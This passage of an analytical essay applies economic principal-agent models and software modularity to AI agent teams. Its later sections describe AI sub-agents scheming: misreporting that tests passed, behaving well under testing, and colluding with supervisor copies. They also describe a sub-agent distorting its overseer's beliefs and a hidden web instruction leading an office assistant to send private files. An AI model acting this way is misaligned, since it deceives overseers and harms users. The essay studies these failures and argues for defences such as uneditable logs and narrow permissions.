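Williamson treated α as fixed over time. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn let it change, reasoning that a badly informed manager asks worse questions, gets less useful answers and so becomes even worse informed. They simulated one manager and one subordinate, both honest, for 100 rounds of decisions in a stable environment. Control collapsed suddenly and permanently in eight of ten runs, and in the other two when run for longer. They conclude that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable.

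That conclusion is stronger than the simulation can support. In an earlier version, the quality of the subordinate's answers was proportional to the quality of the manager's questions, and no collapse occurred. The collapse appeared only after the two researchers raised the quality of the questions to the power of 1.2. They based this change on memory experiments, which found that people distort a message more when it makes little sense to them, but they did not measure the exponent in any firm. They acknowledge that the model proves nothing by itself.

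### A second hurdle or a second chance

Real checkers reject good work as well as letting mistakes through, but the models so far include only the second kind of error. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) studies the trade-off between these errors by comparing a hierarchy, where both managers must approve a project, with a "polyarchy", where either manager can approve it alone.

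Suppose that two screeners judge projects independently, and each accepts 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones. If both must approve a project, 64 per cent of good projects and 9 per cent of bad ones get through. If either can approve it, 96 per cent of good projects and 51 per cent of bad ones do. Compared with using one screener, requiring both to approve means rejecting 16 more of every 100 good projects and 21 more of every 100 bad ones. Letting either approve means accepting that many more of each. The better rule therefore depends on how many good and bad projects come in and what each is worth.

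The table assumes that a good project gains 1 and a bad one loses 1. It also includes a committee of three such screeners who decide by majority.

| Rule | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Net gain, 50 good and 50 bad | Net gain, 80 good and 20 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screener | 80% | 30% | 25.0 | 58.0 |
| Both of two | 64% | 9% | 27.5 | 49.4 |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% | 22.5 | 66.6 |
| Two of three | 90% | 22% | 34.0 | 67.4 |

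The committee of three makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single screener, but the organisation has to pay two more people. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, weigh such gains against the cost of more evaluation. A theorem in engineering shows that enough unreliable components can form a completely reliable system. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, explains that this is of little use to a firm because it takes an infinite number of components, and because people also distort what they tell each other, which more staff would not prevent.

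How strict a screener should be depends on how many approvals a project needs. According to Sah, someone who can approve a project alone should be stricter than someone whose approval is only the first of two required, partly because no one else will review the project afterwards and partly because other screeners will already have rejected some of the projects.

Sah also worries about organisations that divide the evaluation itself, giving technical, marketing and financial departments a veto each. If each department accepted 80 per cent of good projects, only 51 per cent would pass all three. The three vetoes may also protect less well against bad projects than the model predicts, because in the model every screener judges the whole project. If a product works well but nobody wants to buy it, only one department may be able to see the problem.

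False alarms add up as mistakes do. If ten correct parts each needed the approval of one such screener, with no appeal, all ten would pass only 11 per cent of the time. A strict check on every part is therefore practical only if rejected work can be reviewed again.

### A bound for teams of AI agents

Banu combines several of these ideas in a theorem about n AI agents working on separate subtasks. The error amplification factor, A, is the chance that the team's result is wrong divided by the chance p that a single agent is wrong. Without a central checker,

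A ≤ n

and with a central agent that sees every output and detects a fraction d of the errors,

A ≤ n(1 − d)

The proof adds the chances of the separate errors, and this sum is always at least as large as the chance that one or more occur. With ten agents, p at 2 per cent and d at 75 per cent, the bounds are 10 and 2.5, and the exact factors are 9.1 and 2.4. In Banu's example, three agents each write part of a software change, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The combined change fails 27 per cent of the time without a reviewer and 14 per cent with one who catches half the errors.

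The theorem assumes that errors are independent across subtasks, that one surviving error spoils the result, and that the central agent detects the same fraction of errors in every subtask. It also compares the team with one agent doing one subtask. A single agent that did all ten subtasks equally well would fail as often as the unchecked team, so a factor of ten is not evidence that dividing the work did harm. Banu notes that the factors Kim and colleagues measured in actual AI teams, 17.2 without a central agent and 4.4 with one, differ in the direction the theorem predicts but are not estimates of n or d.

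The assumption that d stays fixed is doubtful when a manager is deciding how large a team to build. Williamson's point about limited attention also applies to an orchestrator, which has more to read when more agents report to it. If doubling the team from ten agents to twenty lowered d from 75 to 50 per cent, the chance of failure would rise from 5 to 18 per cent, the same as for ten agents with no checker.

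The theorem also doesn't account for constraints that the briefs omit. If every agent follows its brief perfectly, p is zero, and the theorem implies that the team can never fail, even when a constraint is missing.

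## Economic models of concealment by delegates

Kremer's workers and Banu's agents fail by accident, so their failure rate doesn't depend on what they gain from failing. But a delegate whose aims differ from the principal's may choose to do less than agreed or to misreport what they found. How often that happens depends on what the principal can observe and what the delegate stands to gain.

### Paying for effort that nobody can see

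Suppose a project yields 2,000 if it succeeds and 500 if it fails. The probability of success is two thirds if the delegate works hard and one third if not. The principal sees the yield but not the effort. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. A delegate on a fixed wage bears the whole burden of working hard and gains nothing by it.

The project yields 1,500 on average with effort and 1,000 without. Suppose effort costs the delegate the equivalent of 100, and pay cannot be negative. A bonus of w for success is then worth (2/3)w to a delegate who works and (1/3)w to one who slacks, so the delegate works only if

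(2/3)w − 100 ≥ (1/3)w

which requires a bonus of 300. The principal pays it two times in three, or 200 on average, and keeps 1,300 instead of 1,000. The delegate receives 100 more than the effort cost. The principal can't avoid paying this extra, because a delegate who slacked would still collect the bonus one time in three.

If effort costs c, the bonus has to be 3c, and the principal keeps 1,500 − 2c. When c is above 250, this is less than the 1,000 the principal would keep without effort, so the principal stops paying for effort. Effort adds 500 to the average yield, so it is worth having at any cost up to 500. At a cost of 400, hard work would produce a net gain of 100 for the two of them together, but the principal would have to pay 800 on average to get that work.

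Fines would solve this. With a bonus of 800 for success and a fine of 400 for failure, the delegate would work for average pay of 400, and the principal would keep 1,100. But a delegate who worked hard would still pay the fine one time in three, and many people could not afford to take the job.

The principal could also pay someone to watch the delegate. If effort costs 100, observing it is worth 100 to the principal, who could then pay only the cost of the effort. Observing it is worth 250 if effort costs 250, but only 100 if effort costs 400. Monitoring is therefore most valuable when the cost of effort is neither trivial nor so high that the work is barely worthwhile.

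Dividing the work can make bonuses much more expensive. Suppose five people each do a fifth of the job at an effort cost of 20, and each one's effort raises the chance of success by a fifteenth. If the principal can observe only the final yield, each person needs a bonus of 300, the same as the lone delegate needed for the whole job. The five bonuses cost 1,000 on average and leave the principal with 500, so the principal does better by letting everyone slack. Testing each part separately would help, because each person's pay would no longer depend mostly on what the other four did.

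### Work that is measured and work that is not

Tests seldom cover everything that matters. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for the part of a job that an employer can measure draw effort away from the rest. In one of their examples, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

Suppose that the charity's analyst divides the day between processing records, which the manager can count, and checking them, which the manager can't see. Let the value of the work be the hours of processing multiplied by the hours of checking, so that neither task is useful without the other. On a fixed salary, the analyst willingly works six hours, has no reason to prefer either task, and splits the time equally as the manager asked. The value is 3 × 3 = 9. A bonus for each record might persuade the analyst to work ten hours, but all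 ten would go into processing, so the value would be 10 × 0 = 0. If both tasks are equally tiring, reducing the bonus would not help, because even a tiny bonus makes processing the better use of every hour for the analyst.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best to offer weak incentives or none. They also found a reason for jobs to specialise, with tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another. Two analysts who each do both tasks on a salary produce 6 × 6 = 36. If one only processes records, with a bonus for each, and the other only checks them, on a salary, they produce 10 × 6 = 60, before deducting the cost of the bonus. The bonus still rewards haste, so the checker may have more mistakes to find, and the manager relies on the checker to do six honest hours without any reward for them.

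### Reports from someone with a bias

Some delegates know something that the principal needs for a decision. Suppose the trustees must set next year's budget for home visits. The right amount lies between zero and £1 million, and the trustees consider every figure equally likely. The manager knows the right amount but always wants to spend £100,000 more than that. The manager's bias, b, is 0.1, measured in millions of pounds. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between what the charity spends and what that side wanted.

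If the trustees believed every report, the manager would add 0.1 to the true figure. Once they learned to subtract 0.1, the manager would add more, and exact figures would soon tell the trustees nothing. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the manager can still send a vaguer report, which reveals only which of several intervals contains the true figure.

With two intervals, "low" and "high", the trustees respond to each report by spending the midpoint of its interval. At the boundary, k, the manager must find the two responses equally good, so the amount the manager wants, k + b, has to lie halfway between k/2 and (1 + k)/2. This gives

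k = 1/2 − 2b

In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) work through the case where the bias, b, is 0.1. The boundary between reporting "low" and "high" is at 0.3, and the trustees spend 0.15 after a "low" report and 0.65 after a "high" one. If the right amount is 0.2, the manager would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, and so reports "low". The manager would like to exaggerate a little, but reporting "high" would exaggerate too much. At a bias of 0.25 the boundary reaches zero, and at that bias or above the trustees learn nothing from the reports.

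The trustees could instead let the manager set the budget. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares the two arrangements and finds that a principal should hand over the decision as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Here, the trustees' average loss is about 0.031 if they ask for a report and 0.01, the square of the bias, if they hand over the decision. The last column of the table covers the case where the manager decides, but only up to a ceiling of 1 − b.

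| Bias | Average loss if the trustees ask | Average loss if the manager decides | Average loss if the manager decides under a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

A small bias causes a much larger loss when a manager reports to the trustees than when the manager decides for them. With a bias of 0.01, a manager who decides misses the trustees' ideal by 0.01. A manager who reports can convey only which of seven intervals the truth lies in, and the average loss is 33 times as large.

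Once the manager's bias exceeds about 0.289, the trustees do better to decide for themselves. Reports are worthless by then, so the trustees would spend 0.5 whatever they heard and lose 1/12 on average. Letting the manager decide would lose them the square of the bias, which is more than 1/12. The figure 0.289 is also the standard deviation of the right amount, which measures the trustees' uncertainty. In this example, they should therefore let the manager decide unless the manager's bias is larger than their uncertainty.

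A ceiling removes the reversal, because it stops the manager from overspending when the right amount is already high and otherwise leaves the manager free. With a ceiling, the principal does better than by deciding without any information until the bias reaches 0.5. A veto is less useful because it turns the manager's decision back into a proposal, which the manager again has reason to distort. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

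These results assume that the trustees know the bias. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, note that the conflict often depends on what the delegate has found, in which case reports can be more informative and either arrangement may be better. In their laboratory experiment, workers almost always reported truthfully when their interests matched the manager's and distorted the facts when their interests differed. Managers often kept the decision. Some people also dislike lying, and Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, showed that reports can convey more if lying itself makes the sender worse off.

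These models also assume that the delegate already has the knowledge. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), an expert chooses what to find out. An expert who will make the decision learns only what serves the expert. An expert who can only advise knows that the principal will discount advice based on such information, and so in some cases learns what is equally useful to both. In those cases, the principal does better to ask for advice than to delegate the decision.

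Blume and colleagues found that a few accidental errors can make biased reports more informative. With a bias b of 0.1, if one message in 126 arrives garbled, the manager can use three intervals instead of two, and the trustees' loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Because the trustees allow for garbling, a low report reduces the budget by less, so the manager has less to lose by sending it. When the bias is between a quarter and a half, even a very noisy channel can convey some information, although a perfect one would convey none. The gain is small, however. When b is 0.1, the trustees lose at least 0.03 under any scheme in which the manager reports and they keep the decision, which is three times what they would lose by letting the manager decide.

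### Formal and real authority

Principals often keep the right to decide but approve whatever their delegates propose. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. A principal who knows too little to judge a proposal will approve it for fear of picking something worse, provided the delegate's interests are close enough to the principal's own. The delegate then has real authority without formal authority. For example, directors who first see an annual report when it is finished are usually too late to do anything but approve it.

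A principal who looks into proposals more often regains control but discourages the delegate. Suppose the principal's favourite project is worth 100 to the principal, and the delegate's favourite is worth 90. A delegate who is never overruled investigates hard enough to find the latter 80 per cent of the time, so a principal who approves every proposal gets 72 on average. Now suppose the principal also investigates, and one time in five learns enough to choose independently. If the delegate kept trying as hard as before, the average would rise to about 78. But the delegate gains less from searching when the principal may discard the result. If the delegate's success rate falls by a fifth, to 64 per cent, the average drops to 66, even before counting the principal's time.

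A principal may therefore gain from being too busy to interfere. Aghion and Tirole conclude that, in a sense, the best organisations are always overloaded, although an overloaded principal also approves many projects that a better-informed one would refuse. A promise not to interfere is less convincing, because a principal who learns of a better project will want to choose it. Giving the delegate the formal right to decide makes the promise credible. It can also make the delegate more candid, because a delegate whose aims differ greatly from the principal's may otherwise withhold information that the principal could use to overrule them.

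### Supervisors who take the delegate's side

Much of what delegates know is recorded in documents, which they can withhold more easily than invent. Kartik distinguishes models in which people can lie freely from those in which they can only keep quiet. Keeping quiet achieves little if the principal knows that the delegate has evidence. A delegate whose evidence is only slightly bad will show it to avoid being suspected of hiding something worse. Suspicion then falls on those with worse evidence, who have the same reason to disclose. Silence protects delegates when the principal can't tell whether they are withholding evidence or never had any.

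In a 1986 model by Jean Tirole, which Mookherjee describes, a supervisor watches a delegate on the principal's behalf and sometimes finds proof of how productive the delegate could be. The supervisor can hide this proof but not forge it, and the delegate can bribe the supervisor to hide it. When the supervisor reports no proof, the principal can't tell whether there was none to report or the supervisor hid it.

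Suppose the charity hires a contractor to visit 100 homes. The visits cost the contractor either £60 each or £100 each, with equal probability, and only the contractor knows which. To be sure of getting all the visits, the charity has to pay £100 for each, so a low-cost contractor makes a profit of £4,000. When costs are low, an inspector can find proof of this half the time. If the inspector is honest, the charity can pay £4,000 less in one case out of four, an average saving of £1,000. But the contractor would pay the inspector up to £4,000 to hide the proof, and an inspector on a fixed salary loses nothing by agreeing.

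The charity can match the bribe with a £4,000 reward for proof. An inspector who does not mind risk would accept a salary £1,000 lower in return, because the reward is worth that much on average. Honest inspection would then cost the charity nothing extra. An inspector who dislikes an uncertain income would need extra pay to accept one. If the salary cannot be cut at all, the reward uses up the whole saving.

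Alternatively, the charity can reduce what the contractor gains by hiding its costs. If it orders only 50 visits whenever the contractor claims to have high costs, a low-cost contractor gains only £2,000 by making that claim, and the inspector needs only half the reward. But then 50 homes go without a visit whenever costs really are high. In Tirole's model the principal uses both methods, paying the supervisor for reports and accepting less work from the delegate. The supervisor can still be worth hiring if the salary is low enough, partly because both the supervisor and the delegate will willingly provide proof that costs are high.

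Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, considered what happens if supervisors can forge evidence. An engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces, and the principal sees only that the pieces were delivered. The engineer and the worker do best by always reporting few faults and sharing what they gain. No payment would get the engineer to report truthfully, so the engineer is useless to the principal. The principal can get around this by observing something else that depends on quality, such as customers' complaints, and basing the engineer's pay on it.

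Tirole noted that bribes need not be money and that long relationships help people keep such bargains. This may explain why organisations bring in outside consultants or move officials from post to post. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of two French public organisations, one of them the state tobacco monopoly, as evidence that such bargains exist. Foremen there mostly sided with their workers, and managers found it very hard to learn from them what went on in the workshops.

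Later models differ on how much collusion costs the principal. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, found that collusion costs the principal nothing if the supervisor monitors the delegate's effort and produces verifiable evidence. Baliga, in *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information*, showed that a supervisor can be worth hiring even if nobody can verify its reports.

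In the model from *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003), a supervisor who knows everything about the delegate is no more useful to the principal than one who knows nothing, because the supervisor and delegate can agree perfectly on what to tell the principal. A partly informed supervisor is best, because the delegate still has something to hide from the supervisor, which makes it harder for them to collude.

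*Collusion and delegation under information control* (Asseyer, 2020) gives an example in which a supplier's cost is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Suppose the product is worth 2.5 to the buyer. Without a supervisor, the buyer does best to offer a price of 1 and gains 0.5 on average. An honest supervisor who knew the cost would raise the average gain to 0.67, but one who colluded with the supplier would leave it at 0.5.

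Now suppose the supervisor learns only whether the cost is 2, and cannot tell 1 from 3. The supervisor chooses the price, receives 2 minus that price if the supplier accepts, and pays the buyer 1 if the supplier refuses. If the cost is 2, the supervisor offers 2 and breaks even. Otherwise the supervisor offers 1, and wins or loses 1 with equal probability. The buyer gains the full 0.67. Bribery is pointless because the supervisor would pay for any increase in the price. However, the supervisor must be able to afford a loss of 1. Asseyer suggests that a government could approximate this arrangement by showing purchasing officials the details of a project but not the supplier's past performance. The officials would then also be less able to notice an honest mistake in the supplier's figures.

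### AI agents as delegates

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that economists' models apply to AI teams. They use "scheming" to mean that an AI agent deliberately withholds or distorts information to advance an aim that conflicts with the principal's. They argue that scheming is a rational response to imperfect monitoring if a sub-agent has such an aim, knows things the orchestrator doesn't, and is aware of how it is overseen.

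Rauba and colleagues divide scheming into the same two kinds that economists use for concealment. A sub-agent that misbehaves during a task and covers it up is a case of moral hazard. A model that behaves well under testing so that people will trust it with more freedom later is a case of adverse selection, like the seller of a bad used car who hides its condition until after the sale. They admit that the line is less clear for AI, because nobody has defined what a contract with an AI agent would be. They suggest treating a model's public release as the start of the contract.

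The assumption that delegates have private knowledge fits AI agents well, because an orchestrator could not fit everything its sub-agents read into one context window, as Rauba and colleagues point out. For a person, the limit is time, since monitoring stops being practical once it takes longer than the task. But a sub-agent's actions are easier to observe than a human worker's, because a system can record every search and command, and a developer can run the same agent on the same task a thousand times. Its reasons are harder to recover, since the explanation a model gives may not match the process that produced its answer. The agent may also behave differently if it can tell a test from real use.

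Whether sub-agents have conflicting aims is less certain. Rauba and colleagues rely largely on simulations in which models faced a conflict of goals or the threat of replacement. These simulations show that misconduct is possible, but most sub-agents do more ordinary work, such as searching for supply-chain statistics, and how often they misreport it has to be measured. However, the budget model requires only a small, steady bias, such as a tendency to describe work as more complete than it is. A model might acquire this bias if its training rewarded reports that looked finished.

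The most doubtful assumption is that AI agents respond to pay. Rauba and colleagues illustrate incentives with a gold miner whose employer can't see how hard the miner works. The miner works harder for a bonus because the miner can spend it. A sub-agent has no wages and nothing to buy, and it is unclear what it gives up by working harder. Rauba and colleagues reply that such models suit AI agents better than people, because developers train the agents to optimise an objective. But training a model with a reward does not guarantee that it will pursue that reward afterwards. Their own argument relies on the claim that models have acquired aims nobody gave them, such as self-preservation. They report no experiment on whether promising an agent a reward changes what it does.

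The reward that developers use in training is the closest equivalent to pay, and Holmström and Milgrom's warning applies to it. If the reward depends on passing tests, training strengthens whatever passes tests, whether or not the work is sound. Penalties may be risky too. Rauba and colleagues cite a finding from the simulations that models avoided misconduct only when they faced neither a conflict of goals nor a threat. Threatening to replace a sub-agent that fails might therefore cause the concealment it was meant to prevent.

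In Calvo and Wellisz's model, unpredictable spot checks keep many people working because each fears being caught. If an AI agent does not respond to that risk, a supervisor who reads one in twenty of its transcripts will learn roughly how often something goes wrong but will not make it happen less often.

Indifference to incentives can help the principal as well. The delegate in Aghion and Tirole's basic model doesn't respond to money either, but searches less when the principal is likely to interfere. If a sub-agent searches just as hard when an orchestrator often overrules it, the only drawback of checking is the time it takes, and the principal in the earlier example would get 78 instead of 66. Limits on what a delegate may do, like the ceiling on the manager's budget, apply even better to sub-agents. A developer can remove a sub-agent's access to a payment system, and the limit works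 regardless of the sub-agent's goals. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that people may resent such restrictions and punish the manager who imposes them.

Collusion may need no bribe if the supervisor and the sub-agent are copies of one model with the same aims, and rewarding the supervisor for evidence would then do little to prevent it. Developers can still control whether the evidence can be forged. A sub-agent can write that all tests passed without having run any, and a supervisor that shares its aims can repeat the statement. If the system itself logs each test in a file that no agent can edit, the agents can still leave a failed test out of their reports but cannot invent a successful one, and a person can read the log without having to trust either agent.

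## Design arguments about dividing knowledge in software and AI

A log that agents cannot edit works regardless of their goals, because its designer decided in advance what they could change. Software designers have long argued about such decisions, especially about where to divide a system and how much information each part should have about the others.

### Two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) told a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by phone calls from customers. Tempus adds the parts one by one, and his unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When the phone rings, he loses only his work on the current unit.

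If there is one chance in a hundred of a call at each step, Tempus finishes a watch he has started with probability

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about 43 times in a million attempts. Hora has to complete 111 units for each watch, counting the watch itself, but each takes only ten uninterrupted steps, and 0.99^10 is about 0.90. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long. That is too high, because he allowed five steps for each of Hora's attempts, although nine in ten of them succeed and take all ten. The average number of steps needed to get k in a row without a call is

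(0.99^(−k) − 1) / 0.01

which comes to about 2.3 million steps for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of about 2,000.

Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. With one call per thousand steps, Tempus needs about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,120. If the phone never rang, Tempus would be slightly faster, because Hora spends 110 extra steps joining units.

The failure caused by a phone call is also unusually obvious, since Tempus can see the parts lying on the bench. If a unit held together but had a bent gear inside, Hora would build it into the watch like any other. Simon's example of a safe shows how much it helps to check each part separately. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar trying combinations blindly would need fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve one dial at a time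 and needs only about 500. But the clicks have to be reliable. If every dial also clicked at nine wrong settings, ten billion combinations would still be possible, and the burglar could test them only by trying the door.

### Weak links between parts

The dials of the clicking safe do not affect each other, which is rare. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, those within a room will be almost equally warm after a few hours, but the rooms may still differ. After a few days, the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature.

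When subsystems are only weakly linked, each behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their aggregate behaviour in the long run. One thermometer in each room is therefore nearly enough to predict how heat will move through a building. Likewise, a manager can follow a department through a few totals if it has only weak links to other departments.

Simon noted an exception in the economy, where consumption has strong links to most industries. The charity's privacy rule similarly applies to every task, so the manager could read an accurate summary of each person's work and still miss the breach.

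### Keeping modules ignorant of each other

Simon mostly described systems that already had weak links between their parts. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) asked how programmers should divide a program into modules so that the links between them are weak. A module is a part of a system that someone can build separately, and its interface specifies how other parts may use it.

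Parnas's example is a program that makes an index. It takes lines of text, produces every version of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and sorts all the versions alphabetically. The line "Wealth of Nations" also appears as "of Nations Wealth" and "Nations Wealth of", so a reader can look it up under any of its words.

Most programmers would make each processing step a module: reading the lines, shifting the words, sorting and printing. These modules share tables in memory, so whoever writes one must know how the others lay out their data. Parnas instead started from a list of decisions that were likely to change and gave each to a single module, which hides it from the rest. For example, a line storage module holds the text. Other modules can use it to retrieve the third character of the second word of a line, but they have no access to how it stores the text.

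| Decision that might change | Modules to rewrite if cut by steps | Modules to rewrite if cut by decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory at once | All | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All | Line storage |
| Listing where the shifted lines start instead of storing them in full | Shifting, sorting, output | Shifting |
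| Sorting everything in advance | Sorting, output | Sorting |

The two versions could be identical when they run. They differ in what each programmer has to know, because Parnas thinks of a module as a responsibility that someone takes on, rather than as a stretch of code. (Conway's law, which links the structure of a system to the way its designers communicate, starts from a similar idea.)

Becker and Murphy treat specialists' ignorance of other jobs as a drawback they accept in order to know one job well, whereas Parnas treats ignorance of other modules as a benefit in itself. *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (2016), a summary of a paper Parnas wrote in 1971, reports his view that telling other teams how a module works inside is harmful. Programmers who know such a detail may rely on it, and then nobody can change it without breaking their work. In *Modularization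 by Information Hiding*, Parnas describes compiler and database experts who wrote down a data format on a napkin over lunch. Copies of the napkin went into the files. When the format later changed, nobody updated the napkin, and the two programs stopped working together.

Parnas called his principle information hiding, but it differs from concealment in that everyone knows a module has internal details, and a principal who wants to inspect them can. It still makes concealment easier, because colleagues who don't need to look inside a module are unlikely to discover what its author left undone.

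The evidence in the 1972 paper is slight. The index program was small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two, and Parnas's judgement that the second version was easier to understand was, as he said, subjective. He acknowledged that the second version could run more slowly because its modules call each other far more often, unless special tools combined them before the program ran. He also found a mistake in his design. The shifting module's interface specified an order for the shifted lines that no other module needed, which ruled out a version that produced them in alphabetical order from the start.

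### The value of redesigning one part at a time

Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, list three purposes of dividing a design into modules: making complexity manageable, letting people work in parallel, and leaving room for an uncertain future. They also give a formula for the value of the third. Designers who redo a whole product must accept or reject all of the result, but if the modules are separate, they can keep the improvements and discard the rest.

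Suppose a product has four modules, and redesigning any one of them is equally likely to add 10 to the product's value or subtract 10. If the designers redo all four together and keep the new product only when it is better, they gain 7.5 on average. If they decide separately whether to keep each new module, they gain an average of 5 on each, or 20 in total.

They can also make several attempts and choose the best. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, write Q(k) for the expected best outcome of k attempts made in parallel. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, add up what this freedom is worth across all the modules and subtract the cost of creating the modular design. In a simplified form,

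V = Σ max[σ·Q(k) − k·c − z] − A

The designers choose the best k for each module, and Σ adds up the results. For each module, σ is how widely the outcomes of attempts vary, c is the cost of one attempt, and z is the cost that a change to the module imposes on other modules that depend on its details. A is the cost of creating the modular design.

In the example, σ is 10 and Q(k) is 1 − (1/2)^k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is an improvement. If an attempt costs 1 and z is zero, the best number of attempts at each module is three. These bring in 8.75 and cost 3, so the four modules together yield a net 23. Redesigning the whole product, at a cost of 4 per attempt, yields a net of about 5 at best. Dividing this product into modules is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 18. If z were above 5.75 for some module, the designers should leave that module unchanged.

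The formula applies only if the designers can tell which version is better. If they chose at random among their attempts, the average gain would be zero before costs, however many they made. So trying alternatives separately is most valuable when modules can be tested easily and reliably, as the dials on the safe could be.

Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues applied this method to Parnas's index program in *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design* and obtained results consistent with his conclusions. The agreement between the two lines of reasoning is encouraging, but it concerns one small program and provides little evidence about large projects.

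### What an interface leaves out

The designers of an interface have to predict which details no one else will need, and can leave out only those. Suppose a publisher wants each entry in Parnas's index to show a page number. If the programmers had divided the program by processing steps, the output module could already read the tables that the input module fills, so changing those two modules might be enough. In Parnas's version, no function supplies a page number, so the line storage module has to change as well. His design handles the five changes on his list well partly because he designed it with them in mind.

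An interface that leaves out what a number means can cause an error that nobody notices, as the charity's column of admissions did. This is worse than leaving out a useful function, which is a nuisance but one the programmer will notice. By Parnas's criterion, it was right to hide the format of each hospital's records from the analyst, because that format might change next year. But the interface should have included whether the column counted patients or visits, because the analyst could not use it correctly without knowing.

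Dividing a system into too many modules can be worse than dividing it into too few. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* describes a simulation in which designs with too few modules improved slowly and sometimes settled on an inferior solution. Designs with modules that were too small could keep changing without improving at all, which can happen when each change disrupts neighbouring parts and prompts another change. A designer who is unsure whether two tasks are separate therefore has some reason to keep them together.

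### A sub-agent that cares only about stairs

Parnas's modules have no aims, so a programmer can give each one as little information as possible without worrying about what it will do with its freedom. In *Embedded Agency*, a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant consider parts that do have aims. They use the term "subsystem alignment" for the problem of keeping such parts from working against each other.

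Splitting off a subgoal may be the only efficient way to solve a problem. One argument, however, is that an agent that builds houses should not create a sub-agent that cares only about stairs, because it might build a magnificent staircase where the kitchen should be. The sub-agent should care about stairs only as part of a house. But if it had to know everything about houses, it would be a second house-builder, and the first would gain nothing by delegating.

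Demski and Garrabrant ask how a system can get one of its parts to do a task, instead of just convincing the rest of the system that it is doing so, without giving that part the entire goal. They imagine an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that acts and uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes much more capable than the other, distorting the beliefs may be easier for it than succeeding. A design should therefore not depend on the parts staying equally capable, or on a principal always being able to outwit its delegates.

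Testing can't fully solve the problem either. Suppose a program should only ever output 1, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and nobody can understand its code. The program could output 1 for a very long time and then output 0. Among all programs of a given length that ever output a 0, the longest delay before the first 0 grows faster with length than any function a computer can calculate, so nobody could wait long enough to be certain about an arbitrary program of even moderate length. This is a worst case, since people seldom choose programs at random and can often read parts of them. The argument also offers some support for small parts, because a short program has less room for a hidden exception.

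Demski and Garrabrant accept that the problem may not be very hard for parts that people design completely, or for subgoals that an AI explicitly sets. They worry more about parts found by search, in which a computer tries a huge number of possible programs and keeps whatever performs well. The chosen program may pursue an aim of its own that only coincided with good performance during the search. Today's sub-agents fit both descriptions, because an orchestrator writes the brief, but training, which is a search of this kind, produces the model that carries it out.

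### The case for narrow agents

If sub-agents with their own goals are dangerous, one alternative is to build a system from parts that have none. In 2019, Eric Drexler proposed that a collection of bounded AI services, which he called comprehensive AI services, could do everything a single generally intelligent system could do, with fewer of its risks. One service might design staircases and another check the designs against building regulations, but neither would have a goal of obtaining a house or a plan for doing so.

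Demski and Garrabrant also consider searching directly for ways to make stairs, without building a system whose goal is to make them. They reply that a powerful enough search may still find a program that pursues goals, because planning ahead helps with so many tasks. Defenders of Drexler's view can answer that a program that designs only staircases has little use for long-range plans and no means of carrying them out. This answer is convincing for staircases, but less so for a service that runs a company's research, where planning ahead is most of the job.

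In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues keep Drexler's modular design but allow the parts to be agents that plan and respond to incentives. They make each agent safe by deliberately limiting its knowledge, tools, computing power or permissions. In their example, an office assistant built as a single agent that can read private files, read untrusted web pages and send messages anywhere is vulnerable, because an instruction hidden on a web page could get it to send the files to a stranger. If the agent that reads the web has no access to the files, and the agent with the files cannot send messages, the attack needs both agents to cooperate.

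A limit on an agent, such as having no access to a payment system, works whatever the agent's aims are, and this is the best argument for narrow agents. Hyland and colleagues also expect narrow agents to be easier to test, since each has a short list of permitted inputs and outputs, and expect failures to be easier to trace to a particular part.

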